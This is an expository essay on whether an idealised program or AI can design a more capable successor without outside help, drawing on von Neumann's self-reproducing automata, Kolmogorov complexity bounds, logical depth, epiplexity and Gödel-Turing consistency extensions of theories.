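# Can an AI Build a More Capable Successor Without Outside Help? Formal Arguments About Intelligence and Self-Reproduction

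## The question and the ideas it needs

Whether a machine can design a machine more intelligent than itself without outside help is a question in the theory of idealised agents, the mathematical study of reasoners with unlimited time and memory. The question matters because the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, a long and rapid run of machines each more intelligent than the one before, requires machines that can design better machines. Logicians, computer scientists and information theorists have reached different answers, mostly because they measure intelligence in different ways and allow the designer different kinds of help.

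Suppose a computer is sealed off from the world, with no network, keyboard or sensors, and runs a single program whose only instruction is to write a better program. The original program is the parent, and the one it writes is the child, or successor. If the program rewrites itself, the old version is the parent and the new version is the child. A lone parent creates its child without a collaborator or any information from outside itself. Alexander (2020) asked in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* whether an artificial general intelligence in this position could create a more intelligent one, and proved that, under certain conditions, the parent outranks the child.

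### Two intuitions

Many people feel that the answer must be no, because a maker cannot give what it lacks. Lee's *Descartes' Causal Principles* sets out an old version of this idea, Descartes's principle that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing has at least as much reality as the thing itself. The philosopher Dennett's *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* describes the popular version as the belief that only "a big, fancy, smart thing" can create a lesser thing, and that no pot ever made a potter. Dennett thinks this belief is false. His counterexample is natural selection, which produced skylarks without understanding anything.

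Chess also supports Dennett's point. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) already accepted that a chess machine might defeat its programmer. Programmers wrote the free chess program Stockfish without needing to play at its level. Its developers say it is now stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware, and TechSpot puts its rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak.

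They had a great deal of help, though. Volunteers lend Stockfish's developers computing time, and the program's neural networks train on more than 100 billion positions that another engine has evaluated. Descartes' principle is about a thing's total cause, which for a chess engine includes the programmers, the rules of the game, the hardware and all those positions, so the engine can beat the programmers without violating the principle. The principle limits what a maker can produce only when the maker is the whole cause, as the lone parent is meant to be.

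AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, is a harder case. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that it used no human games. It had only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to describe, and it became superhuman. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, still find something external in self-play, because the rules and the winning condition do not change with the program's current estimate of good play. They are right that these stay fixed, but if the rules are in the parent's own code from the start, the parent has used only what it already contained. Whether AlphaZero had outside help therefore depends on what counts as part of the parent.

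### Existing, finding and knowing

The question "Can the parent make a better child?" combines three questions: whether a better child exists among the parent's possible outputs, whether the parent can find it, and whether the parent can know that it is better.

Merely producing a better program is easy. Suppose the program in the sealed computer only prints every possible string of characters, shortest first. If a better program exists in that computer's language, the printing program will eventually print it among all the other strings.

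Something can exist among the possibilities and still be almost impossible to find. Dennett illustrates this with the Library of Babel, which he borrows from a story by Borges. The library holds every possible 500-page book with 2,000 characters per page, drawn from a set of 100 characters. That makes 100^1,000,000 books, compared with perhaps 100^40 particles in the observable universe. The library contains a flawless text of every play that anyone could write at that length, but a visitor who picked books at random would have practically no chance of finding even one grammatical sentence. Writing a play amounts to finding the right book. A parent with a better child somewhere among its outputs faces the same problem until it has some way to select.

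Finding the right answer also differs from knowing that it is right. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example with a learner and a teacher. The teacher has a hidden rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. The learner knows in advance that the rule adds up some fixed selection of the last three binary digits and answers 1 if the sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The hidden rule adds the last two digits. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. It may now guess the right rule, but it cannot yet know that the guess is right, because a rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers. The two rules disagree about the number 1, so asking about 1 shows the learner which is correct. The learner can then work out the answer for every whole number without the teacher, but its certainty still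 depends on what it knew beforehand about the form of the rule.

A parent's task is harder than a guessing game because the child it must judge may be more intelligent than it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes this task as apparently very hard. An argument about one of the three questions may not apply to the others. For example, a parent that can never certify a better child might still produce one by luck.

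### What counts as outside help

Outside help is anything the child's design draws on that the parent did not already contain. At least these candidates come up in the literature:

- Data. This includes text, but also sensor readings and the results of experiments. Zenil and colleagues add that a huge body of real data can be nearly worthless as correction if it repeats what the system already represents.
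- Random bits. A deterministic parent's code fixes everything it will ever write. A parent with a coin to toss can write things that its code alone does not determine.
- A collaborator. Alexander considers two parents that each write part of a child and keep their part secret from the other.
- An external test, such as a proof checker that rejects invalid proofs, or a clock that measures how fast a program runs.
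- Extra computing time.
- A source of unprovable truths. The standard example is an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle in general, such as whether any given program will ever stop.

Computing time is the awkward item on the list, because it brings in no new fact. Zenil and colleagues have an example that makes the trouble exact. A row of *n* digits contains a single 1, equally likely to be in any place, and the rest are 0s. The row itself fixes where the 1 is, which is worth log₂ *n* bits of information. A program with time to inspect only *b* of the digits learns, on average,

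log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) · log₂(*n* − *b*) bits.

With eight digits, that is zero bits before the first look, two bits after four looks, and all three bits after seven. Nobody tells the program anything between looks. In classical information theory, the extra looks are no help, because the information was in the row from the beginning. But a program that must answer after four looks may need the extra ones to find the answer.

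The formal results differ in which of these items they exclude, so a theorem about a parent with no data and unlimited time concerns a different parent from a theorem about one with a deadline. This explains much of the apparent disagreement among the results. Alexander gives the parent unlimited time and rules out the secretive collaborator. Lu includes the help in the definitions. For a stated resource *A*, the class C(*A*) contains every yes-or-no task that a program with access to *A* can decide, however long it takes, and any further resource must be explicitly added to *A*. By contrast, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, counts computing power, along with data and the environment, among the external resources that open-ended improvement may need.

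### Agents as programs

Proofs need precisely defined objects, so these theories replace the agent with something much simpler. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, imagines an agent in an empty room, without stimulus or reward, where it does nothing but list theorems forever. In the mathematics, the agent is just the set of statements it knows, and some program must be able to produce that set.

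Producing a set in this sense means enumerating it. For example, a program can take 2, 3, 4 and so on in turn, look for divisors, and print each number that has none except 1 and itself. It never finishes, but it eventually prints every prime number and nothing else, so the primes are an enumerable set. A program that enumerates a set need not print the items in order of size, so with some enumerable sets, a long wait for an item doesn't show that it is missing from the set, because the program may still print it later. Some sets are not enumerable. For example, no program can list all the programs that run forever and nothing else.

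An agent knows a statement, in this setting, if the statement would appear on its list sooner or later when someone ordered it to spend eternity listing what it knows. A truthful agent is one that knows only true statements. If "9 is prime" ever appears on the list, the agent is not truthful, however good the rest may be. In symbols, with K*φ* for "the agent knows *φ*", truthfulness is the requirement

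K*φ* → *φ*.

Deductive closure is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knows "221 is 13 times 17" and "if 221 is 13 times 17, then 221 is not prime" also knows "221 is not prime". The corresponding rule is

K(*φ* → *ψ*) → (K*φ* → K*ψ*).

The rule applies again to each conclusion it yields, so although a single step looks harmless, there is no limit to the number of steps. No real reasoner has deductive closure, because an agent that had it and knew the basic laws of arithmetic would also know the factors of every number, including numbers too large for any physical computer to factor.

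### What a theory cannot prove about itself

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them, and it is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can enumerate its axioms.

The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so it can be coded as a number, much as a computer stores a text file. The claim "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1" then becomes a claim about numbers, which the language of Peano arithmetic can express. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this claim is true but has no proof from those axioms. It can be proved from the stronger axioms of set theory, but if set theory is consistent, the claim that it is consistent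 has no proof from its own axioms.

Theories are relevant to parents and children because a truthful agent with deductive closure behaves much like a theory, with its knowledge as the theorems. Alexander cites the logician William Reinhardt's version of Gödel's result for such agents, by which a suitably idealised truthful agent cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a related limit among the formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps to make the next.

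### Ordinals

Some of the arguments measure agents with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω (omega), the smallest ordinal above every finite number. After ω comes ω+1, and the sequence goes on from there. Alexander makes them concrete with programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal above those of everything it prints:

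- The program "End" stops at once and prints nothing. It stands for 0.
- A program that prints "End" and stops stands for 1.
- A program that prints the program for 1 and stops stands for 2.
- A program that loops for ever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, stands for ω.
- A program that prints the text of that loop and stops stands for ω+1.

The loop is only a few lines long, which shows that a program can stand for an infinite ordinal without being large.

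The most important property of ordinals here is well-foundedness, which means that every strictly descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. A descent from ω+1, for example, may go first to ω. The next step must be to a finite number, such as a million, after which at most a million steps remain. That number can be as large as we like, so starting at ω+1 sets no limit on the length of the descent, though every descent is finite. Fractions lack this property, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on decreases forever. An ascending sequence of ordinals can also continue forever.

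### Why idealise

Real agents forget things, run out of memory and make mistakes. Alexander ignores these limits because the noise they add would hide the structure of knowledge. Alexander borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, likening this simplification to the frictionless plane in physics. No such plane exists, but a student who works out how a block slides down one learns what gravity contributes and can add friction afterwards.

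Something similar holds for agents. If a parent with unlimited time and perfect logic cannot do something, a faster computer will not make it possible. We can establish such a limit with an idealised model but not by experimenting on actual programs, because an experiment might always have stopped too soon.

A real parent may not face the same limit, because it has not drawn all the consequences of what it knows, and a child might exceed it just by drawing more of them. In chess, for example, the rules make the game finite and determine which moves are best in every position. An agent with deductive closure that knows the rules therefore already knows those moves, and no child could outplay it. We can't infer from this whether a child could outplay a parent that has limited time to think.

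Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to argue that information theory has the same difficulty. Shannon's theory and its algorithmic counterpart, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out everything in AlphaZero's final network from the rules and the training algorithm, so by either measure the program learned little or nothing from millions of games. To an observer with limited computing power, it plainly learned a great deal. When a theorem about idealised agents seems to forbid something that machines already do, the first thing to check is whether the assumption of unlimited computing power explains the conflict.

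## Can a machine build something more complex than itself?

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine at least as complex as itself. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks compiled from von Neumann's lectures and drafts, starts from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that machine tools make things simpler than themselves, and any machine that builds another should be the more complex of the two, because it seems to need a full description of the other machine plus rules for assembling it. The second is that living things have offspring as complex as they are, and over many generations simple organisms have had far more complex descendants.

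Von Neumann compared machines by what he called their "complication". He meant how involved a thing's purposeful operations are, however intricate its structure. A heap of scrap metal may take longer to describe than a sewing machine, but it has little complication in this sense because it does nothing. Von Neumann admitted that the idea was vague. He expected a proper definition only after people had studied some examples in detail, as had happened with energy and entropy in physics.

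### A critical size

Von Neumann suggested that both observations are correct, but for machines of different sizes. Below some minimum number of parts, a machine can build only machines less complex than itself. Above that minimum, it can build machines of equal or greater complexity, which can build others more complex still, and the process "can become explosive". He said he had no good estimate of the minimum, but guessed that it was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. In a survey of self-improving software, Yampolskiy (2015) quotes this threshold alongside Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion and a similar forecast by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

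Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine shows that some machine is above the minimum, but his only support for the claim that all smaller machines fall below it was everyday experience of machine tools. He acknowledged that the minimum also depends on what the parts can do. If a single part could already reproduce, there would be nothing left to explain. In many programming languages, for example, a program of a line or two can print its own complete text, because the language and the computer already provide nearly everything it needs.

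### The self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as rigid bars, switches, muscles that contract, and devices that join or cut. A coded description of any machine can take the form of a tape, which is a chain of bars where a side bar stands for 1 and a missing side bar for 0. The machine has three units:

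- The builder, A, reads a tape that describes any machine X and assembles X from the loose parts. It uses up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns any tape into two identical tapes.
- The controller, C, switches the other two units on and off, and can tie things together and cut them loose.

Suppose the machine A + B + C holds a tape describing X. The controller first makes the copier produce two copies of the tape, then makes the builder construct X from one of them. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

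None of the three units can reproduce itself, and so far the machine has made only X. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C. If tape(X) stands for the tape that describes X, a machine that holds its own description does this:

(A + B + C) + tape(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + tape(A + B + C).

The child has the same three units and its own tape, so it can repeat the process. The parent cannot, because it has used up its tape, but Burks notes that the parent would still have a tape if the copier made three.

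The tape needs to describe only A, B and C. If it also had to describe itself, it would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains how von Neumann avoided this. The builder follows the tape as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) points out that living cells use DNA in the same two ways, and that von Neumann had the idea several years before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953.

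### Where the larger description comes from

This child is only as complex as its parent. Von Neumann then added a further unit D, which can be any machine at all, for example a calculator. If A + B + C holds a tape that describes A + B + C + D, the result is

In von Neumann's model of self-reproduction, a machine can build something more complex than itself if it is given a description of what to build. Part A builds whatever a tape describes, part B copies the tape, and part C controls them both. If the tape also describes an extra part D, the machine builds a new machine that includes D and gives it a copy of the tape, so that (A + B + C) + tape(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + tape(A + B + C + D).

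The child can do everything its parent's three units can do, and it can also calculate, so the parent appears to have built something more complex than itself.

The child looks more complex than its parent only if we leave the tape out of the parent. The tape already contained a complete description of D, and von Neumann said that on any reasonable view a description is as complex as the thing it describes. If we count the tape, the child's design contains nothing the parent lacked. The child's own offspring is another A + B + C + D with the same tape, so later generations are no more complex than the child.

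To go further, the lineage needs a new tape, written by a designer or produced by accident. Von Neumann considered a random change to a single element. A change to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing, and a change to the tape's description of A, B or C usually produces a child that cannot reproduce. But a change to the description of D produces a child with a different unit D′ and a tape that describes D′, so later generations inherit the change. Sayama and Nehaniv observe that nothing in the design causes such changes. The design also doesn't favour changes that make D′ more complex.

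The artificial-life researcher Barry McMullin argues that von Neumann's real problem was this growth of complexity, and that copying was only a step towards solving it. Copying alone is easy, since a growing crystal does it. The advantage of von Neumann's design, on McMullin's reading, is that the same A, B and C can reproduce with any D attached. Machines of every degree of complexity therefore share the same copying machinery, and small changes to the tape can lead from simple machines to complex ones without anyone redesigning it. *From Idea to Reality* quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who drew the same lesson for biology, that organisms can become more complex by extending their genetic instructions while their basic biochemistry stays the same.

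Von Neumann's text supports McMullin. He did not count crystals as self-reproducing because he required that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations, and the last of his five main questions was whether machines could build increasingly complicated types. He promised positive answers to the questions about construction and self-reproduction, but said the last question still had to be formulated more clearly.

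Even if a path leads from simple machines to complex ones, a line of machines may not follow it. *From Idea to Reality* describes experiments by Nils Aall Barricelli, who began on graph paper and in 1953 moved to the computer of von Neumann's group at Princeton. In his earliest versions, whole numbers on a strip of squares copied themselves into other squares, and when two copies collided, they produced a different number. The numbers reproduced, passed on mutations and adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli saw that they would never become anything more complex than numbers. He got complex cooperating groups only after he changed the rules so that a number could not reproduce without another number.

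### An exact limit

The usual exact measure of complexity is descriptive complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The descriptive complexity K(*x*) of an object *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and stops. (This K is unrelated to the K for knowledge in the rules for truthful agents.) A million zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin flips has a K of about a million, because no program that prints it can be much shorter than the record itself. The choice of programming language matters little, because changing it alters K by at most a constant, however long the object is (Doubrovinski, 2026, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*).

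Suppose that the parent is a deterministic program that takes no input, runs, and halts with the child's text as its output. To describe the child, we can take the shortest program that outputs the parent's text and add an instruction to run that text. Together these make a program that outputs the child, and the added instruction has the same length *c* whatever the parent is. Therefore

K(child) ≤ K(parent) + *c*.

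It might seem that the line could gain *c* bits in every generation, which would come to 100 million bits after a million generations if *c* were 100. In fact the limit is far lower. To describe the *n*th descendant, we need only the parent, the number *n*, and a loop that runs the program, then runs its output, and so on *n* times. We have to write the loop only once, so

K(*n*th descendant) ≤ K(parent) + K(*n*) + *c*,

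with a slightly larger *c*. A whole number *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, plus at most about 2 log₂ log₂ *n* bits to mark where it ends. For a million generations that is 20 bits plus about 9. A thousand times as many generations would add only about 11 more.

The line can gain these few bits. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a message in which Peter de Blanc imagined a machine that copies itself but raises a model number in its memory by one each time. It has infinitely many different descendants, and there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so some descendants must have a higher K than the original. This refutes the claim that a machine can never output one more complex than itself. But only the model number changes, so every copy works exactly as the first did.

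The number *n* appears in the bound because someone has to specify which generation to look at. If the parent's own code determines when to stop, *n* follows from the code, and the limit falls back to K(parent) + *c*. The same reasoning applies to the program in the sealed computer that prints every possible string. It prints programs far more complex than itself, but a program with a million incompressible bits comes after roughly 2^1,000,000 other strings. Specifying which string to pick takes about a million bits, and whoever picks it supplies that extra information.

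These bounds hold for parents of every size, so there is no critical size above which descriptive complexity starts to grow explosively. If von Neumann's explosive growth is possible, either what he called complication is something other than K or the extra bits come from outside the parent.

### When the environment does the copying

The constant *c* can hide outside help. It covers the programming language or, for a machine in an imaginary world, that world's laws, which may do most of the building. Doubrovinski gives an example in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state by one fixed rule that looks only at nearby cells. In his example, each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any finite pattern eventually turns into four separate copies of itself, later into sixteen, and so on without limit. The rule does all the copying, even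 if the pattern consists of a million random bits.

Doubrovinski, who developed the theory with the language model Claude, wanted a definition of self-reproduction that excludes such cases. An object counts as a self-reproducer only if it meets four conditions:

- The number of its copies grows without limit.
- It has one part, the code, whose changes mostly reappear in the offspring, and another part, the machine, whose changes mostly do not.
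- A short program can work out the machine from the code.
- If someone removes the machine, the code stops multiplying.

The rule that copies every pattern fails the last condition, because it copies the code whether or not the machine is there.

We cannot check these conditions just by watching the object. Doubrovinski proves this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, the offspring's machines are built from the parent's code, while in the second they are copied from the parent's machine. As long as the parent's machine matches its code, the two worlds have identical histories. But if someone damages the parent's machine, its offspring have intact machines in the first world and damaged ones in the second.

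Doubrovinski intends the definition to include von Neumann's machine, but only conjectures that it does. Von Neumann's later version of the machine is laid out on a grid of cells, and he never specified every cell. A proof would also have to show that the offspring never collide, and a simulation can check this for only finitely many generations.

### Coin flips and selection

The limit on deterministic parents does not apply to a parent that can flip a coin. If the parent writes the results of *k* flips into its child, the child's K nearly always rises by about *k* bits. There are fewer than 2^(*k*−*j*) programs shorter than *k* − *j* bits, so fewer than one in 2^*j* of the possible results can be output by a program that short. With 1,000 flips, the chance that some program shorter than 990 bits outputs the results is below 1 in 1,024. Twenty flips in a single generation add about 20 bits,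 which is about as much as a million generations can add without a coin.

Random bits alone do not make the child any better. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, argued in a 1952 paper that a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer if random variation supplied different ways of playing and selection kept the good ones. Ashby saw intelligence as largely a matter of selection, because generating moves is easy compared with choosing the right one.

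Ashby's designer still has to provide a test, but testing who has won takes less skill than playing chess well. Anyone who knows the rules can see who has won, even if they could never have found the winning moves. Each use of a test also settles a measurable amount of the design, such as ten bits when the best of 1,024 random variants is kept. This doesn't conflict with the bound on K, because the random variation comes from outside the program.

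Barricelli tried something similar in 1959 and 1960. When two of his number patterns competed for the same square, they played Tac Tix, a relative of the game Nim, and the result decided which one got it. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the share of patterns that played with some skill grew in several 1960 runs. Results varied, and in one run a parasite stopped the improvement. Barricelli also chose the game and fixed how the program read a sequence of 16 numbers as a strategy. The experiment therefore supports Ashby's recipe only for a small game with a good deal of outside help.

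Self-reproducing machines can vary even in a deterministic system. Sayama and Nehaniv describe evoloops, self-reproducing loops that Sayama introduced in 1999 in a deterministic cellular automaton. The loops vary when they collide, and natural selection then acts on the variants. The bound still applies to the whole grid, because the starting state and the number of steps determine everything on it. A single loop could in principle be more complex than the starting state, since specifying which loop we mean takes extra bits. In practice the loops tended to become smaller, because small loops reproduce faster.

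The programmer Matt Mahoney did not want to count evolution of this kind as self-improvement. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), he asked for a simulated world in which agents make themselves more intelligent without an external fitness test or outside information on how to improve. Three months later he posted a small self-improving program and a draft definition. In a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), he added that the agents must know their goal, know how to compute it, and be able to test themselves or their offspring against it. By this standard, evolution, machine learning and human education are not recursive self-improvement.

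If a program of the kind Mahoney wanted is deterministic, the bound applies, and the K of its descendants can grow only logarithmically with the number of rewrites. Mahoney also conceded that his definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary goal-directed program whose output would improve if it ran longer. Self-improvement in a closed system may therefore amount to longer computation, and K does not account for computing time.

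### Complexity and ability

A perfect chess program can be very short. From the current position, it lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends. It scores the final positions as wins, draws or losses, then works backwards, assuming each side always chooses its best option. The program contains little more than the rules of chess, so its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is low. But it would never finish choosing its first move, because there are about 10^120 possible games by Claude Shannon's estimate. Stockfish is much longer and plays imperfectly, but it can choose a move within seconds.

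K can also rise without any gain in skill. If someone pasted a million random bits into a part of Stockfish that the computer never reads, Stockfish's K would rise by about a million, but it would play the same. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* attributes some of the confusion to the word "complexity", which suggests a machine with incomprehensibly many gears, whereas K is only the length of a program.

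Mathematical proofs illustrate the same point. A short program could list every possible proof from a set of axioms, shortest first, and stop when it reached a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because the program is short, its output would have a very low K. Yet mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find a proof.

The post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* applies this to machines that build machines. A short interpreter, which is a program that can run any other program given to it as data, can imitate programs of any complexity because the extra complexity is in the data. The post replies to the argument that a machine cannot improve itself because it can build only machines that it could already simulate. With unlimited time, the parent would have no use for the child. But the child may run much faster than the parent's simulation of it, so a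 parent with a deadline could gain a lot by building it.

Doubrovinski had the same problem with K when trying to measure how much of its own reproduction an object performs. One measure is the K of the simplest machinery that could replace the object's own, but this can be low even when the machinery is elaborate, because the machinery may have a short description such as "the first machinery that this search finds to work". Doubrovinski therefore also proposes a measure based on the length of the shortest proof that some machinery works. A search cannot replace this proof, because a finite search can confirm that a machine has made a thousand copies but not that it will go on making copies forever.

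High values of K are also impossible to prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that each consistent formal theory has a limit, *L*, such that the theory cannot prove that any particular object's K is above *L*. A parent that reasons within one such theory could never prove that its child's K was above *L*, even if it had just written a billion coin flips into the child.

### Counting computing time

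The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth, which counts the computing time that K leaves out. Roughly, an object's depth is the time that its shortest program, or one almost as short, takes to produce it. A million zeros are shallow because their short program finishes quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program just prints a stored copy of them. A table of the best move in every chess position is deep if, as seems likely, its shortest program and all those almost as short need an immense search to produce it.

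This table is a child that a lone parent could build. Given enough time, the short search program could write the whole table, and a player with the table could make perfect moves at once. The table's K would be hardly greater than the program's, so by that measure the parent would have added almost nothing, although it would have turned a player that never moves into one that moves immediately.

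Bennett also proved that a quick process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with a very small probability if it uses coin flips. A parent therefore cannot avoid the computing time by guessing. But an object can be deep without being useful. The result of pointlessly scrambling a string a trillion times might be as deep as a table of good chess moves.

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, comes closer to measuring what a learner could use. It is defined for an observer with a fixed limit on computing time. Among the programs that can predict the data within that limit, we choose the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to record what it fails to predict. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data. The average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer.

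Suppose some data take 10,000 bits to record without any predictions, and a 1,000-bit program predicts enough to reduce this to 6,000. The program and the remaining noise then total 7,000 bits, and if no other program gives a lower total, the epiplexity is the program's length, 1,000 bits. Adding 5,000 random coin flips to the data raises K and increases the noise to 11,000 bits, but the epiplexity remains 1,000.

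Computation can raise epiplexity without any new data. In this sense, AlphaZero created information by playing chess against itself. An observer with limited time can learn patterns from well-played games, such as which pieces are worth protecting, and a program that contains these patterns may be much longer than the rules of chess.

A lone parent can therefore give its child usable information that the parent had not yet worked out, without violating the bound on K. Epiplexity still does not measure ability, because it is defined without reference to any task. A collection of weather records might have the same epiplexity as a collection of chess games, but it would not help anyone play chess.

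## Successors that can prove more than their parent

A direct measure of ability for an agent that only proves theorems is the set of theorems it can prove. One such agent is more capable than another if it can prove everything the other can and at least one more theorem. By this measure, a parent working alone can build a more capable successor without luck, data or search.

The measure ignores time, so a child that proved the parent's theorems a million times faster, but no new ones, would not count as better. It also makes sense only for sound theories, whose theorems are all true. A contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent theory would rank highest despite being worthless.

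### Adding a consistency statement

Suppose the parent reasons in a sound theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and its code includes a program that lists T's axioms. It builds the child as follows:

1. It translates the program into a formula of arithmetic that is true of a number exactly when that number codes an axiom of T.
2. With this formula, it writes the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from these axioms", or Con(T) for short.
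3. It prints a program that lists the axioms of T together with Con(T), and derives theorems from them.

This is routine translation, like the work of a compiler. The child reasons in the theory T + Con(T).

The child can prove everything the parent can, because it has all the parent's axioms. It can also prove Con(T), the statement that no proof from T's axioms ends in 0 = 1, which the parent cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem. The child is also sound. Every theorem of T is true and 0 = 1 is false, so Con(T) is true. The child's axioms are therefore all true, and so is everything that follows from them by valid logic.

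Since the child is sound and a program can list its axioms, it can become a parent in the same way. The lineage is

T₀ = T, Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ).

*Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each theory in this sequence is strictly stronger than the one before. The starting theory T need not be fully sound, as long as it is right whenever it proves that a program halts.

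The recipe can fail even if the parent's theory is consistent. One example is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this theory, because Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the added axiom. But the theory proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would also be a contradiction in any theory that includes it. A parent with this theory that follows the recipe adds the statement that its theory is consistent, which makes the child's theory inconsistent. The recipe therefore needs a first theory that is more than consistent, and the parent has to rely on whoever chose its axioms for that.

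The lineage stays within the bound on descriptive complexity, because a program for Tₙ needs only the program for T, the number *n* and a loop. In de Blanc's self-copying machine, a higher number did not change how a copy worked, but here a successor with a higher number can prove more.

### Myhill's machines

The logician John Myhill described a lineage of this kind in "The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction" (1964). Case writes in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that Myhill considered machines that build altered copies of themselves, including mirror images, and machines that evolve deterministically so that each generation is a better automatic theorem prover. Case thinks this was the first published work to connect computability theory with self-reproducing machines. He describes Myhill's provers in only one sentence and doesn't explain how they improve,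 but adding consistency statements would be one way.

To continue the line, each prover must also be able to print a program like itself. Von Neumann's machine did this with its tape. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows more generally that a program can always obtain its own text and compute with it. Case had used von Neumann's construction to understand the theorem, and was amazed when Kleene told him he had done the reverse.

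Myhill's paper prompted later work by Case that treats reproduction and ability as separate matters. Case considered sequences in which each machine builds the next and a program fixes in advance what each one can compute. The line can return to its first member after any chosen number of generations, or end with a machine that cannot reproduce. Reproduction itself therefore does not force a line to improve or decline.

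### What the parent cannot prove about its child

The parent has built a better prover, but it cannot prove that the child is consistent. The child has all of the parent's axioms, so if the parent could prove the child consistent, it could also prove itself consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Each prover in this lineage can prove that its ancestors are consistent, but not that it or its descendants are.

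The parent cannot even prove that its child can prove a theorem that the parent cannot. To do so, it would have to prove that some sentence is unprovable in its own theory. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so this would again amount to proving its own consistency. The most it can prove is that, if its theory is consistent, the child can prove a sentence that the parent cannot.

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) attributes to Alan Turing the view that anyone who endorses the axioms of a theory T has a principled reason to adopt Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. This gives a person who already trusts T a good reason to add an axiom that the parent cannot prove. The parent runs a line of code that adds Con(T), and it would run that line even if T were unsound. The method requires no outside data or collaborator, but only someone outside the parent is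 in a position to know that it works.

### Past the finite generations

So far the lineage has one generation for each finite number. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing extended this sequence of theories through the infinite ordinals. Let T_ω be the theory that has all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A short loop can list these axioms, so a parent that reasons in T could skip the intermediate generations and print a prover for T_ω. This prover can show that each Tₙ is consistent, but not that T_ω is. Adding Con(T_ω) gives T_ω₊₁, and the process continues from there.

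Con(T_ω) has to be a sentence of arithmetic, so it must refer to the axioms of T_ω through a program that lists them. Many programs list the same axioms, and a theory may be unable to prove that two given programs list the same ones. The theory at stage ω+1 therefore depends on which program, or notation, is used for ω.

Turing showed how much depends on the choice of notation, with a result that covers every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass a certain mechanical check". Fermat's Last Theorem, which he used as an example before anyone had proved it, can take this form because a program can test one combination of numbers after another. The usual notation for ω is a loop that prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose we change the loop to test one more combination before printing each item. If it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, it prints the notation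 for ω+1 instead of the next item. That notation is a program that prints the loop's own text.

Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the altered loop prints the same output as the usual one and stands for ω. If there were a counterexample, the theory at stage ω would include the axioms of stage ω+1, one of which is that the theory at stage ω is consistent. It would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. T is strong enough to formalize this reasoning, so T proves that if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, the theory at stage ω is inconsistent. The prover at stage ω+1 has the consistency of that theory as an axiom, so it proves Fermat's Last Theorem.

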